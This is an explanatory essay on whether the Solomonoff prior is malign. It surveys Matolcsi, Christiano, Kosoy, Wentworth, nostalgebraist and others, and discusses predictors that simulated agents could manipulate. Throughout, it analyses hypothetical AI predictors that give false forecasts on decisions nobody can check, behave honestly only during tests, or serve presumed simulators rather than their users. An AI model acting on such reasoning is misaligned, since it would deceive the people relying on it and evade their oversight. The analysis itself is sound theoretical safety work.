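David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the worry doesn't depend on the universal prior. He imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always tries to make honest predictions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. The humans ask the oracle for the probability that, ten years from now, their president will approve of how they handled the crisis, both if they go to war and if they give in.

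The humans would win the war by any ordinary calculation, and the aliens' terms are unjust and burdensome. But the oracle knows philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which simulated beings could greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Simulating only the oracle and its inputs takes little computation. Civilisations that want to influence oracles might run millions of these simulations for every real decision of this kind, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in one.

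Next the oracle considers what the simulators want. Human values seem unusual, and the aliens' values seem more common among the civilisations that might exist, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would reward the answer they want by later showing the oracle an approving president if it recommends giving in and a disapproving one if it recommends war. The oracle therefore reports that giving in is more likely to win approval. Matolcsi adds that simulators with different goals would all want humans to hand power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators value and serves those values.

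A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that if every possible simulator exists somewhere, learning that one is simulated reveals nothing about what the simulators want. Wyeth replied that if only one universe is in a position to interfere, one could, at least in principle, use the prior to identify its values. If there are many, their values may still overlap enough to push predictions the same way. Such an overlap would be enough in the case of Matolcsi's oracle, where only a slight majority of simulators need to side with the aliens.

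Matolcsi's first diagnosis is that the oracle and the humans have different evidence. A farmer whose planet the aliens are about to take over protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed, but to the oracle, the farmer is just one sentence of input. A designer could make the oracle assume that the humans are as real as it is, but this wouldn't be enough, because simulating all of humanity on Earth would still be worth the resources for a civilisation that could influence the future of a whole universe by doing so.

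### What the humans should have asked for

Matolcsi puts more blame on the question. The humans asked for probabilities, but they cared about the outcome weighted by its importance. A decision in the real world could determine who controls a large part of the universe, while the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects only the small world the simulators provided.

The weight of each case should then be its probability multiplied by how much depends on the decision there. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions for every real one, and a real decision matters a billion times as much as a simulated one. The odds are a million to one that the decision is simulated, but after weighting by importance, the real case outweighs the simulated one by a thousand to one. Suppose also that in the real world the president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving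 in with probability 0.3, while the simulators always show disapproval of war and approval of giving in.

| Odds used, real to simulated | Approval after war | Approval after giving in |
|---|---|---|
| By probability, 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0000009 | 0.9999993 |
| By importance, 1000 to 1 | 0.899 | 0.301 |

The oracle's beliefs are the same in both rows. Only the second gives the humans an answer they can use.

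Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He expects simulators to be very interested in the rare moments when people think about simulations, so while writing the post he thought he was probably in a small simulation of his own. On a beach, he would put the chance below one half. He also saw a decent chance that a thank-you message from the simulators would soon appear in the sky, but he would have refused a friend's $100 bet on it, because money is worthless to someone whose simulation is about to end. He makes nearly all decisions as if he were in the real world and advises readers not to change their lives because of the argument.

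This depends on simulated decisions mattering less. A civilisation with a huge universe could make them matter more by running large simulations, or by rewarding the people in them with resources outside the simulation. Matolcsi admits this in a footnote but thinks it matters even more to decide correctly if one is in the huge outer universe. That is a good answer when someone in the outer universe faces the same decision, but it is less convincing when the decision is peculiar to one small world, because then the simulators could promise the simulated people more than the real ones have to lose. In the example above, they could bring the odds back to even by making each simulated decision matter a millionth as much as the real one, a thousand times what the example assumes. Over a million simulations, that adds up to about as much as is at stake in the real decision, so only a civilisation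 with at least that much to spare could do this.

The universal prior becomes relevant to Matolcsi's argument if the universe is infinite. Infinitely many oracles are then in the same position, and infinitely many see each outcome, so the oracle needs a way to weight them. The universal prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and to moments within them that can be located with shorter pointers. Simulators can then gain weight by placing a single simulation where a short program can locate it, instead of running millions. Matolcsi finds it natural to weight universes this way but "very wacky" to weight moments this way. A friend who accepts the theory told him that humanity's creation of the hottest object in the known universe must have greatly benefited everyone's souls, because people near such a conspicuous event are easier to point to.

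Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same. If he is right, fixing how the prior treats predictors wouldn't remove the danger, because his oracle already knows it is a predictor running on a computer.

### Can an agent simply act as if it were real?

An AI that makes its own decisions could do Matolcsi's weighting itself, for example by following updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent picks the policy that would do best on average over all the situations it might have been in, rather than updating on its observations and then picking the best action. If the same policy governs one real copy of the agent and a million simulated ones, the real copy's influence can determine which policy is best.

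Christiano and Kosoy discussed this reply in 2016. Kosoy agreed that UDT would tell an agent to behave as if it were outside the simulation, and thought an agent hardly needed UDT for this if its actions mattered much less inside the simulation than outside. But the agent had to know already what it valued, and many proposals have an AI learn its values, for example through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. Kosoy imagined an alien superintelligence called Mu that simulates such an AI and surrounds it with "mumans", beings who look and act like humans but have Mu's values. If the AI thinks it is probably watching mumans, it will conclude that the values it should learn are Mu's.

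Weighting by importance can't easily correct this, because importance has to be measured by what the agent values. An AI that cares about human welfare can see that more human welfare depends on its decisions in the real world than in a simulation. An AI that is still unsure whether to serve humans or Mu has no common unit for comparing the two cases. Christiano accepted the point, but added that something like the universal prior still played a role in every credible proposal for working out an AI's values.

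Someone later objected in the same thread that Mu can tamper only with AIs inside its own simulation. If every copy of the AI assumes it is real, the real one will learn the right values, even though the simulated ones will learn the wrong ones. The reply was that the designers would need a formal rule for which hypotheses to exclude, and that nobody knows how to write one. The objector conceded that they had missed this difficulty. A program doesn't come labelled as a simulation, and a rule that excluded every universe containing computers that simulate people might exclude the real one.

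Commenters on Wyeth's post argued over whether an agent could avoid the problem by refusing to cooperate. The case for refusal was that simulators will copy an agent's observations only if they expect to influence it. If the agent's policy is to ignore them, they have no reason to start, and the probability of being in their simulation falls to zero. The objection was that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any policy, and it wouldn't notice that those beliefs had been manipulated. Its model of the world would simply predict disaster for most of the available actions. The agent can't ignore that prediction without a reason to distrust it, and the reason would have to come from the same model. Refusal therefore seems to work against simulators the agent can recognise, but not against a false prediction it can't trace to them.

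UDT may also replace one kind of manipulation with another. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* gives the example of a perfect predictor, Omega, that tosses a coin. On tails, Omega offers the agent $10. On heads, it pays the agent $1000, but only if the agent would have refused the $10 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of refusing is worth $500 on average and a policy of accepting is worth $5. A UDT agent therefore refuses the $10 even after seeing tails, when refusing can no longer earn it the $1000.

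An agent whose prior covers all computable universes may make the same kind of sacrifice for any of them. Wyeth calls this a tax to universes that the designers know are not ours, and considers such an agent "malign in about the same sense as the Solomonoff prior". He wants agents to keep updating at least until they know as much as their designers.

Updating rules out universes that contradict the data, so they no longer affect the agent's decisions. But it doesn't rule out Adversaria's simulations, which match the data by design. An agent that updates first and then acts on the resulting probabilities is in the same position as Matolcsi's oracle. In the discussion of Wyeth's April post, someone described an agent that considers only what its actions cause, but has worked out that 99.9 per cent of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience. That agent obeys, even though it would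 never knowingly trade with another universe. So designers who follow Wyeth's advice still need the weighting by importance, which requires the agent's values to be settled.

### "It's not a big deal"

Charlie Steiner began a 2022 post expecting to show that the universal prior wasn't malign, because there seemed to be too many complicated worlds for the few simple ones to manipulate. After some rough estimates, he decided that it was malign, and titled the post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal*.

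In Steiner's estimates, the manipulators' advantage depends on how many people use the prior. The intended hypothesis has to pick out one person or computer from all the similar ones in the universe. The manipulators have to pick out our universe and then one user of the prior within it. If only one person ever uses the prior, picking out the user takes no bits, and picking out the universe takes perhaps a few hundred, far fewer than the intended hypothesis needs. If everyone uses it, the manipulators have to pick out one user from as many candidates as the intended hypothesis does, so they lose their advantage and an ordinary user is probably safe. The first person to use the prior for a very important decision is still at risk, because that person is easy to single out.

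Steiner thought this hardly mattered, because nobody has a machine that computes the universal prior. Practical methods, such as training a neural network of fixed size, are unaffected by universes they can't simulate. A system could try to reason about the manipulators in general terms instead, but Steiner doubted that it could work out what they wanted without simulating their universe.

In 2016 Kosoy had taken nearly the opposite view, that the problem would arise in most realistic AI designs. The world is too complicated for an AI to simulate in full, so any capable AI has to reason about it abstractly. An AI that finds a good argument that some superintelligence has a strong incentive to simulate it can reasonably conclude that it is probably in a simulation, whether or not it uses the universal prior.

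One of Steiner's readers similarly asked why an AI that expects simple things couldn't work out what the simplest manipulators would probably do. Steiner answered that a simple universe can have complex inhabitants, as ours does, and that the long-term effects of a string of output bits are usually unclear. But he allowed for exceptions, such as if someone built a bomb that could destroy the universe and set it to explode when the predictor printed a 1. It might then be possible to guess that most manipulators would prefer a 0.

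## Does enough data remove the threat?

Even if simulated agents start with most of the weight, the loss bound suggests that they can't use it for long. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised this objection in a review of Xu's post. Xu had relied on the fact that no predictor can beat the universal prior on every possible string. Wentworth pointed to the much stronger guarantee that, in any world a program can generate, Solomonoff induction eventually predicts as well as the best program for that world. Agents who specialise in our world have to predict as well as that program or lose their weight. So a user who gives the predictor enough data before asking it anything should be safe.

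If a deterministic program generates the data, it is a theorem that enough data removes the threat. Any other program that contradicts the data is eliminated at its first wrong prediction. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so the total weight of those that have matched so far but will fail later must shrink towards zero. The true program keeps its initial weight, so the programs that will fail later eventually have almost no weight relative to it.

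The theorem doesn't establish when this happens, and Wentworth conceded that nobody can compute how much data is enough. A few symbols can specify an enormous number, so a short program can contain agents who stay accurate for longer than any user will exist.

### When the data depend on the predictor

Because M is uncomputable, the guarantee doesn't cover a world that contains a second Solomonoff inductor, or a world that reacts to the inductor's output. In Wentworth's extreme case, someone uses a copy of the predictor to see which bit the original assigns the higher probability, and then always produces the other bit. The original gets every bit wrong, while random guesses would get about half right.

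A more natural case is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a universal prior to choose actions that earn it reward. Its actions affect what data it sees next. If its leading hypotheses predict disaster behind a certain door, it leaves the door shut and never collects the data that would refute them. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a predictor announces that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because depositors then withdraw their money. Simulated agents who wanted that outcome have predicted it correctly, so they keep their weight.

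Part of the guarantee holds even here, because the dominance inequality applies to every string, whatever produced it. M's total log loss therefore never exceeds a rival program's by more than the rival's description length, plus a constant. In the extreme case, M's probabilities stay close to one half and its log loss is barely worse than the coin's. But the inequality only compares M with other forecasters, so it doesn't help the bank, which failed because of the forecast.

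Wentworth concluded that Solomonoff induction is malign only in particular settings. Researchers already knew that it works poorly in worlds that contain the predictor, so Wentworth expected a better theory of such worlds to solve the problem of malign agents too, without separate work on them. Wentworth did not intend this as reassurance about practical use, since real predictions do affect the world.

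### Decisions nobody can check

Christiano replied that the agents need only be able to recognise some important decisions on which the user gets no feedback. They can then be honest everywhere else.

In the sealed room example, the true text never enters the data if the users never put anyone in the room to write it. The loss bound counts only predictions that later data confirm or refute, so agents can lie about the text every time the users ask for it without losing any weight.

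Christiano agreed that malignity wouldn't matter if users got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe. The second condition is needed because feedback can come too late to help. If the agents predict that a new machine is safe to switch on, and it kills everyone nearby, Bayes' rule will remove those agents from the mixture only after the deaths.

Christiano also did not see how a better treatment of reflection would help. One proposed treatment replaces Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. Christiano thought this would have an identical problem. A creature in a computable universe might have the problem too, even if it never runs the universal prior and only uses mathematics to estimate what the prior would predict. These arguments are informal, but the sealed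 room is enough to show that Wentworth's first diagnosis was too narrow, because feedback can be missing even when the data don't depend on the predictor.

Christiano didn't think the problem was likely to be very important in realistic cases, though. It arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its own prior, and its builders would want to avoid that anyway, because a system that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself uses its computing power poorly.

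Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback and thought it came closer to the central issue than the review had, but understood feedback as information about which answer is right, whenever that information arrives. If users can recognise the right answer, they can put examples into the training data before they rely on the predictor, and agents who lie about the examples lose their weight. If the agents can recognise a class of decisions that the users can't judge, the users can't produce such examples for that class.

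The reply was that users also have to find the relevant inputs. They can do this in advance through adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a system misbehave. Or they can correct errors during use, as long as no single error is catastrophic. If they can do neither, being able to judge any given answer won't protect them the first time a dangerous input comes up.

By this point, the two sides agreed that data remove the agents only if the data include the kinds of decisions the agents would lie about and the right answers to them. Collecting such data is much harder than collecting a lot of data, and harder still if the agents can tell a test from the real thing, because they can then answer every test honestly. Some algorithms are designed to get the missing answers when they are needed, by requesting help whenever their leading hypotheses disagree.

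### A thousand errors in a trillion predictions

Suppose the intended hypothesis is 1000 bits long and predicts every bit of the data correctly and with certainty. Its weight stays at 2^(−1000), while the weights of all programs together start at no more than 1. An error here means that the mixture gives the true bit a probability of one half or less. Each error removes at least half of the remaining weight, because at least half was on programs that didn't print the true bit. After 1000 errors, at most 2^(−1000) is left. The intended hypothesis still has that much weight, so no other program has any left and there can't be another error.

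Apart from constants, this is the standard theorem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states that, for any deterministic computable sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

A thousand errors in a trillion predictions is an error rate of one in a billion. Someone who checked a million of the predictions at random would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no errors. But the theorem doesn't restrict where the errors fall. If one prediction in the trillion decides something irreversible, that prediction could be wrong without violating the bound.

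The agents are unlikely to cause anywhere near a thousand errors, because the weights would have to follow a particular pattern. The last group to lie would need as much weight as the intended hypothesis, the group before it twice as much, the one before that four times as much, and so on up to the first group, which would need half the entire prior. If the agents have a thousand times the weight of the intended hypothesis when the user starts to rely on the predictor, they can cause only one error after that by all lying at once, and at most nine by lying in groups, since 1001 can be halved only nine times without falling below 1.

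The agents can mislead more when the source is random. Even a predictor that knows the source exactly will then make some number of errors, E. The theorem for this case limits Solomonoff induction to E errors plus an excess that grows no faster than the square root of E. Agents can avoid detection by shifting probabilities instead of making plainly false predictions. If the true chance of an accident is 0.6 and the mixture gives 0.4, the additional log loss averages only 0.12 bits, so a 1000-bit allowance covers about 8,500 such predictions. A user who takes precautions whenever the chance is above one half would wrongly skip them each time.

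### The same bound for a predictor that can run

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* who found the case against the Solomonoff prior unconvincing suggested reasoning about a cut-off version instead. This version gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed length N and excludes any that run longer than a time T. A computer could, in principle, run it. The commenter said it keeps the important properties of the ideal method, including the limit on errors.

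Lucius Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proved a bound of this kind for programs with limited length, running time and memory. Giving all 2^N programs of N bits equal weight still favors simpler ones. A program that needs only k bits can have anything in the remaining N − k places, so 2^(N−k) of the programs behave identically. Together they have a 2^(−k) share of the total weight, the same as a k-bit program has in the universal prior.

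The rest of the proof follows the usual one. For any k-bit program that stays within the limits, the predictor's total expected log loss is at most k bits more than the program's. If an efficient 1000-bit program predicts a deterministic source perfectly, the bound of a thousand errors applies again. If the best efficient program is only approximately right, its errors add to the total. The proof doesn't show that a good efficient program exists for any given problem. Bushnaq observes that people predict many things fairly well with a feasible amount of computing, but admits not knowing why.

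The bound in *From SLT to AIT* also doesn't require new inputs to resemble old ones. It still holds if a system trained on pictures of animals outdoors has to classify animals indoors. But it limits only the sum of the errors, so it doesn't guarantee protection against agents who behave well in training and lie afterwards.

Another commenter made this objection in the discussion of Wyeth's post, and was willing to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could rule out programs with goals of their own. The critic first described the bounds as asymptotic or average-case. The defender replied that the bound limits the total expected error over all the data. The critic already knew this, and answered that a program with goals can predict very well overall, keep its error far below the limit, and still choose when to be wrong. It could also make false predictions about actions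 that nobody is likely to take. If it predicts that an option would end badly and the user therefore avoids it, the user never gets data that could show the prediction was false.

The defender was right that the theorem applies to any amount of data and isn't just asymptotic. But the critic's objection still holds, because one well-timed error uses up only a small part of a 1000-bit allowance. The theorem doesn't establish that a program that would make such an error exists or has enough weight to matter, and the two commenters had only intuitions about this. The defender thought a general predictor running some other program inside it would almost never be the shortest way to write that program. The critic thought a moderately complex world could easily take more bits to describe than a general predictor does.

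Both can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing a world takes 10,000 bits and describing a general predictor takes 1000. The predictor has to learn about the world from the data. If its prior suits this world no better than the outer prior does, learning adds about 10,000 bits of log loss, making the total 1000 bits worse than the direct description. If its prior suits the world better and learning adds only 8000 bits, the total is 1000 bits better. The critic had specified an inner predictor with a better prior. Whether one exists depends on the same kind of bit count as Christiano's original argument and can't be determined from a bound on total loss.

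### Waiting for a pivotal moment

Wyeth expects the threat to fade because pivotal moments, which have short descriptions and matter to Adversaria, become rare. For example, fewer than 2.1 million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or less. They make up at most about two in a million of the first trillion moments, and two in a billion of the first quadrillion. As pivotal moments pass without interference, Predictoria's inhabitants should gradually learn that they aren't in a simulation of this type.

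The counting is a theorem, but the link between easily described moments and important ones is an assumption, though a plausible one. Wyeth considers the conclusion fairly clear-cut but doesn't think it answers the malign prior argument, because descriptions lengthen so slowly. If the moments are numbered in order, a typical one among the first trillion takes about 40 bits to specify, and a typical one among the first quadrillion about 50, so the simulators need only ten more bits to wait a thousand times as long. Fear of Adversaria could therefore influence decisions for many years, especially the important ones.

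Learning from uneventful moments can also be slow. Suppose the simulated copies have a thousand times the weight of the real planet, spread evenly over ten moments when interference could occur. After nine of those moments pass without interference, the remaining copies still outweigh the real planet by a hundred to one.

Dai's proposal to restart copies from the latest real history would help the simulators maintain their weight. Adversaria could then use all of its trillion copies, worth about 40 bits, for each moment it cares about, instead of dividing them among those moments. By this rough estimate, which doesn't yet account for how rare such civilisations are, the copies could outweigh the real planet at any moment that takes fewer than 40 bits to specify.

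Restarting can't sustain Adversaria's influence forever, though. A program has to print the camera's whole record, so the program for a restarted copy must follow an undisturbed simulation up to the restart and then switch to the copy. Specifying where to switch takes bits. The prior also fixes the weight of every such program before any data arrive, even for copies that Adversaria starts very late, and these weights have a finite sum. The weight left for future interference must therefore shrink toward zero, as in the theorem behind Wentworth's objection. Dai's proposal helps explain how Adversaria could keep interfering, but it doesn't show that the influence would last. Neither Dai nor Wyeth calculated how quickly the influence would decline, and if the decline is slow, it could easily outlast the people making the decisions.

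## Does the argument survive when the prior has to be computed?

No computer can run the universal prior. In August 2024, nostalgebraist argued that this is a problem for the simulated agents as well as for people who want to use the prior, because the agents live inside computer programs.

The people whose decisions Christiano's agents want to influence might live in a universe that allows hypercomputation, meaning calculations that no Turing machine can do. Those people could use the universal prior itself, but the agents, who live inside a Turing machine, couldn't simulate them. The agents can simulate a computable universe, but people there can at best use a computable substitute for the prior.

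The agents' behaviour affects the universal prior, because the prior includes the program they live in, but they can't work out what effect they want to have on it. They can work out what they would like users of a stand-in to believe, but the stand-in may give their program hardly any weight. People who design a predictor for practical use will probably favour fast programs, and the agents' program simulates billions of years of history before printing anything useful.

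### A universe that simulates itself

The agents can influence a stand-in only if it runs their own program. So when they simulate a world where someone uses the stand-in, their simulation contains a copy of their own universe. That copy contains agents running the same simulation, and so on without end. Each copy runs more slowly than the one around it, because the computer also has to simulate irrelevant stars and galaxies and run all the stand-in's other programs.

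If the copy advances one year for every million years outside it, agents in year 10 billion can see their own universe only as it was in year 10,000. If a user's predictor reads a bit from one of the agents' cells in year 20 billion, they won't see this in the copy until year 20 quadrillion, far too late to change the bit.

There may be ways around this. As nostalgebraist noted, agents who learn that a predictor has read a cell once can guess that it will read the same cell again. Deciding what to write there is much harder, because they would have to forecast events in the user's world that happen long after the point their simulation has reached.

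The agents could also avoid the loop by simulating only the history before anyone switched the predictor on, which contains no stand-in and so no copy of the agents. They could finish simulating it, write out the camera's record and add a lie at the end. But the user's predictor has to run the agents' program up to the same point. If the agents obtained the record by simulating the user's world step by step, the predictor has to repeat that work, so it needs enough computing power to recompute the history of its own world. A real predictor is a tiny part of its world and has far less power than that.

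More generally, nostalgebraist doubted that one candidate in a search could steer the whole search. If a candidate understood the search well enough to do that, one could discard the others and consult only that candidate. The malign prior argument requires that understanding a predictor well enough to manipulate it takes less computing power than running it. This might be true, but nostalgebraist had never seen anyone discuss it.

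### Ten experts and a pyramid

One defender replied that gaps like this are common, because different algorithms for the same problem vary enormously in efficiency. If ten experts advise a government, one of them can guess how the government will decide whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a second government and hiring copies of the experts. Someone objected that the other nine can make the same guesses, so each expert has to reason about what the rest are planning. The defender answered that this is an ordinary game in which everyone moves at once, and that players can clearly do well in such games despite the circularity.

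Another participant gave an example that avoids the circularity. Several people have to find the volume of a pyramid, and each has different measurements. Someone who is good at geometry and knows what kind of measurements the others have can work out who will find the exact volume and who can only narrow it to a range. They don't need to know how the others think, as long as the others are good at geometry too. In the same way, agents might work out which kinds of universe are common, what kinds of minds live in them and what those minds would do, without simulating any of them in detail.

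This kind of reasoning seems enough for crude influence. A commenter imagined that our universe has a simple program and a centre we can reach by rocket, where we leave a plaque declaring that the answer to every question is SpongeBob. We don't need to know who might simulate our universe, because anyone who does and looks at its centre will find the plaque. Christiano's agents have a harder task because they must match one particular camera's record before they can lie, and knowing which kinds of universe contain cameras doesn't tell them what that camera recorded. The scheming expert likewise has to give good advice until it is time to mislead the government.

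### When small errors aren't small

The defender of the expert example also thought it reasonable to treat the agents' approximation of the universal prior as exact. Competent agents would make it as accurate as they could, and theorists often study an ideal case first and correct for the differences later.

nostalgebraist replied that an arbitrarily small difference can sometimes change the whole character of a problem. Mathematicians call these singular perturbation problems. A simple example is the equation εx² + x − 1 = 0. If ε is exactly zero, the only solution is x = 1. If ε is 0.01, one solution is still close to 1, but there is another at about −101, and making ε smaller only moves it further away. Someone who set ε to zero to make the equation easier would never know about the second solution. nostalgebraist's own example was the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's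 wing. It takes up almost no space, but engineers who leave it out will be wrong about how the air affects the wing.

Simulated agents can't compute the universal prior exactly, so the approximation they consult differs from the prior that contains them. Their approximation contains agents with a cruder approximation, which in turn contains agents with an even cruder one. The outermost agents' observations depend on the whole series, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small. Even the first approximation's error may not be small, because nostalgebraist knew of no result showing that a single program can approximate the prior as closely as one likes. Giving every program exact access to the prior wouldn't solve this, because a weighted sum over programs with that access is no longer the universal prior.

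The defender agreed that this was the crux and that the argument would fail if the problem were singular, but thought it probably wasn't. A chess program has to account for an opponent who is considering the program's own moves. Some programs model both sides as moving at random after the first few moves, and they still play quite well. This is some evidence that crude models of self-reference can work. But programmers can test a chess program against real opponents, and there is no comparable test for a model of the universal prior.

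The defender also suggested a prior over a finite set of programs that always halt, some of which contain clever agents. A computer could calculate this prior exactly. But the agents would have to understand a predictor that runs their program and many others, so they would still need the gap in computing power.

### An oracle that programs can consult

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed how a reflective oracle, the device Christiano mentioned to Wentworth, could make this kind of self-reference consistent. Any program can query the oracle about whether a given program, possibly itself, will print 1 with a probability above some threshold. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above the threshold, no if it is below, and possibly a random answer if the two are equal.

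The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with a probability above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the rules permit a random answer in that case. Rock-paper-scissors similarly has a stable solution because players can choose at random.

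With such an oracle, one can define a version of the universal prior whose programs can consult it. Agents could then reason about the prior that contains them without an endless series of approximations.

A critic in the 2024 thread doubted that the agents could use this prior to send a message. If they do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent prediction is random noise. If they do whatever it predicts, many predictions are consistent, and nothing determines which one the oracle will make. For example, a program that copies the oracle's answer could always print 1 or always print 0.

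The defender answered that predictions can be informative even when several are consistent. If agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, the oracle has narrowed down the choice by 99 bits. The critic thought this could happen only if the agents ignored the oracle, but conceded that in ordinary games a stable solution can be very informative about what each player will do, even though each player's choice depends on the other's. The critic still wanted a formal model, and nobody in the thread provided one.

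The case that produces noise seems a poor model of Christiano's story, because his agents benefit when the user believes the prediction and so have no reason to defy it. The case may be a better model of a user who knows about the agents and tries to do the opposite of what they want.

### Who is there to deceive?

Another participant thought nostalgebraist was basically right, but would have said "the hypothetical is confused" rather than that the argument was wrong. On this view, one can't tell whether an uncomputable prior is malign without knowing how someone got access to it. If they have only an approximation, one has to know what kind it is and how much others would care about influencing its user.

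Someone else filled in these details by imagining an AI with a component that estimates which computable universe it is in. The rest of the AI acts on the estimate without considering whether anyone might have manipulated it. The component could reason about other universes abstractly, much as Christiano did in his post, without needing to simulate them. This participant didn't expect AI systems that grow out of language models to work this way. Such systems could probably disregard universes full of manipulators, as people can.

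Even with such a component, nostalgebraist wasn't sure why anyone would manipulate it. If everyone lives in some computable universe and wants to know which one, anyone who might manipulate the prior could also be deceived by it. They would be spending their own resources to make reality a place where others deceive beings like them. If they expect others to reason as they do, they can see that everyone is better off leaving the prior alone so that everyone can trust it.

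The other participant accepted that this could happen, but thought there might also be worlds whose inhabitants become powerful without learning to reason this way. Those inhabitants would be safe to deceive, as long as the deceivers could tell that they weren't in the same position themselves. This differs from Xu's point about a prior that everyone refuses to use, because here everyone can go on using it.

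### Eight hundred bits

A commenter on Xu's post estimated how far a physical computer could get by trying programs in order of length. Suppose each of the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe tests one program per Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, until the universe's heat death in about 10^110 years. That is 10^161 Planck times, so the atoms would run about 10^241 tests, or 2^800. The search would never get past programs of about 800 bits, or 100 bytes.

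Programs with agents can be short enough to fit well within this limit. Xu estimated the length of a program for a Game of Life universe with agents and an output channel at 16 bytes. An intended hypothesis of a megabyte far exceeds the limit.

Running time is a much bigger obstacle for the agents. The estimate gives each program a single Planck time, but agents need time to evolve, work out the prior and prepare their output. Giving each program 10^60 steps would lower the limit to about 600 bits, and nobody knows whether a civilisation could do all this in that many steps.

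A commenter on nostalgebraist's post reached a similar conclusion by considering how the prior would be approximated. Anyone approximating the universal prior on Earth would have to stop long before a program containing agents printed its output, so those programs would contribute nothing. In a universe with vastly more computing power, someone could run those programs to the end and would see a prior that the agents had manipulated. If that is right, an approximation becomes vulnerable to these agents only as it improves.

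Xu replied to objections of this kind that limits on time and memory count against every hypothesis, including those without agents. For example, a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* pointed out that a predictor with a time limit will usually have to rule out our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes too much computation. That also rules out the intended hypothesis, at least in the form that simulates physics from the beginning.

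The defender of time-limited induction didn't see this as a loss, because most of science outside particle physics already consists of finding approximations that take less computation. The critic replied that scientists judge a theory such as evolution by its own simplicity, not by that of every shortcut biologists use to work out its consequences. A predictor that keeps whatever program happens to work may not contain anything like a scientific theory, which is why the critic worried about programs with goals of their own.

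With a time limit, the competing programs are therefore a fast model of the camera's surroundings and a fast program that reasons, rather than two simulated universes. Mikulik had already suggested that a program could specify a reasoner directly, without waiting for one to evolve. But then the program has to contain a description of the reasoner, and Xu's 16 bytes no longer indicate how long it would be.

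### What an approximation keeps

Philosophers of science have also asked how much of the ideal an approximation can preserve. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a short proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. As in Wentworth's extreme case, each new bit in the proof's sequence is the one the predictor gave the lower probability. A computer that can run the predictor can also produce this sequence, but the predictor loses at least one bit at every step and never improves. The idea goes back to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because a computer can't run its predictor to build the sequence.

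Running an approximation for longer doesn't reliably solve this problem. Estimates of M(x) can only rise, but a prediction is a ratio of such estimates, so it can get worse with more computation. The user also has to decide when to stop, and a practical method needs a stopping rule that a computer can follow. Such a rule makes the whole method computable, so there is some sequence it will never learn.

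*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that two defenses of Solomonoff induction conflict. The first is that the choice of universal machine doesn't matter in the long run, because priors based on different machines come to agree as data accumulate. The second answers the objection that nobody can compute these priors by pointing to computable approximations. But two computable approximations may never come to agree, even if the data come from a computable source.

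Neth's result makes it harder for simulated agents to know whom they are trying to influence. If users approximate the prior differently, the agents have to guess each user's time limit and method as well as their universal machine, and they can't count on more data to bring the users' predictions together. But users also lose the guarantee that they will eventually learn every computable source, and have to rely on the weaker error bound for programs that fit within their computer's limits.

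Sterkenburg also notes that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and limits that make it count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. So even a proof that the universal prior is malign wouldn't show that a particular approximation is. One would have to examine how that approximation chooses its programs and how long it runs them. Neural network training, for example, doesn't try programs in order of length.

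### Reasoning about agents without running them

Christiano's advice to avoid being much weaker than the agents inside one's prior is advice about efficiency. If a predictor made the best possible use of its computer, no program inside it could predict better with fewer resources. The defender in the 2024 thread agreed that such a predictor should have no trouble with malign agents, but pointed out that real algorithms are rarely that efficient. Christiano added that removing the malign hypotheses isn't a good solution, because it makes the predictor even less capable.

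The person Christiano was debating objected that a predictor can reason about what the agents would do without running them, and that this doesn't have to waste any computing power. Christiano agreed that this was better, but still thought it a strange way to learn about the world, because the predictor should be able to learn directly anything useful that the agents have learned.

The objector replied with a case where it would be rational for a predictor to reason about simulators. Physicists can measure the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, but can't explain its value. Suppose the best explanation turned out to be that simulators like to simulate universes with exactly that value. Nobody has found evidence for this, but the example shows that a ban on reasoning about simulators could exclude a correct hypothesis.

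On a real computer, several of Christiano's premises fail. A predictor can't run a simple universe long enough for agents to evolve in it, and those agents can't reproduce the predictor's camera record by simulating its whole world unless the predictor has enough computing power to simulate that world itself. The count in bits also becomes much less useful, because it compares programs that the predictor can't run. The count would have to be redone for programs that fit within the time limit, and nobody has estimated their lengths.

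The premise that a predictor might come to believe it is in a simulation is much less affected. Kosoy's 2016 version and Matolcsi's oracle need only a predictor that can reason about other minds and their incentives. Such a predictor could make a false forecast on a question where it gets no feedback, even if it has never run a program containing an agent.

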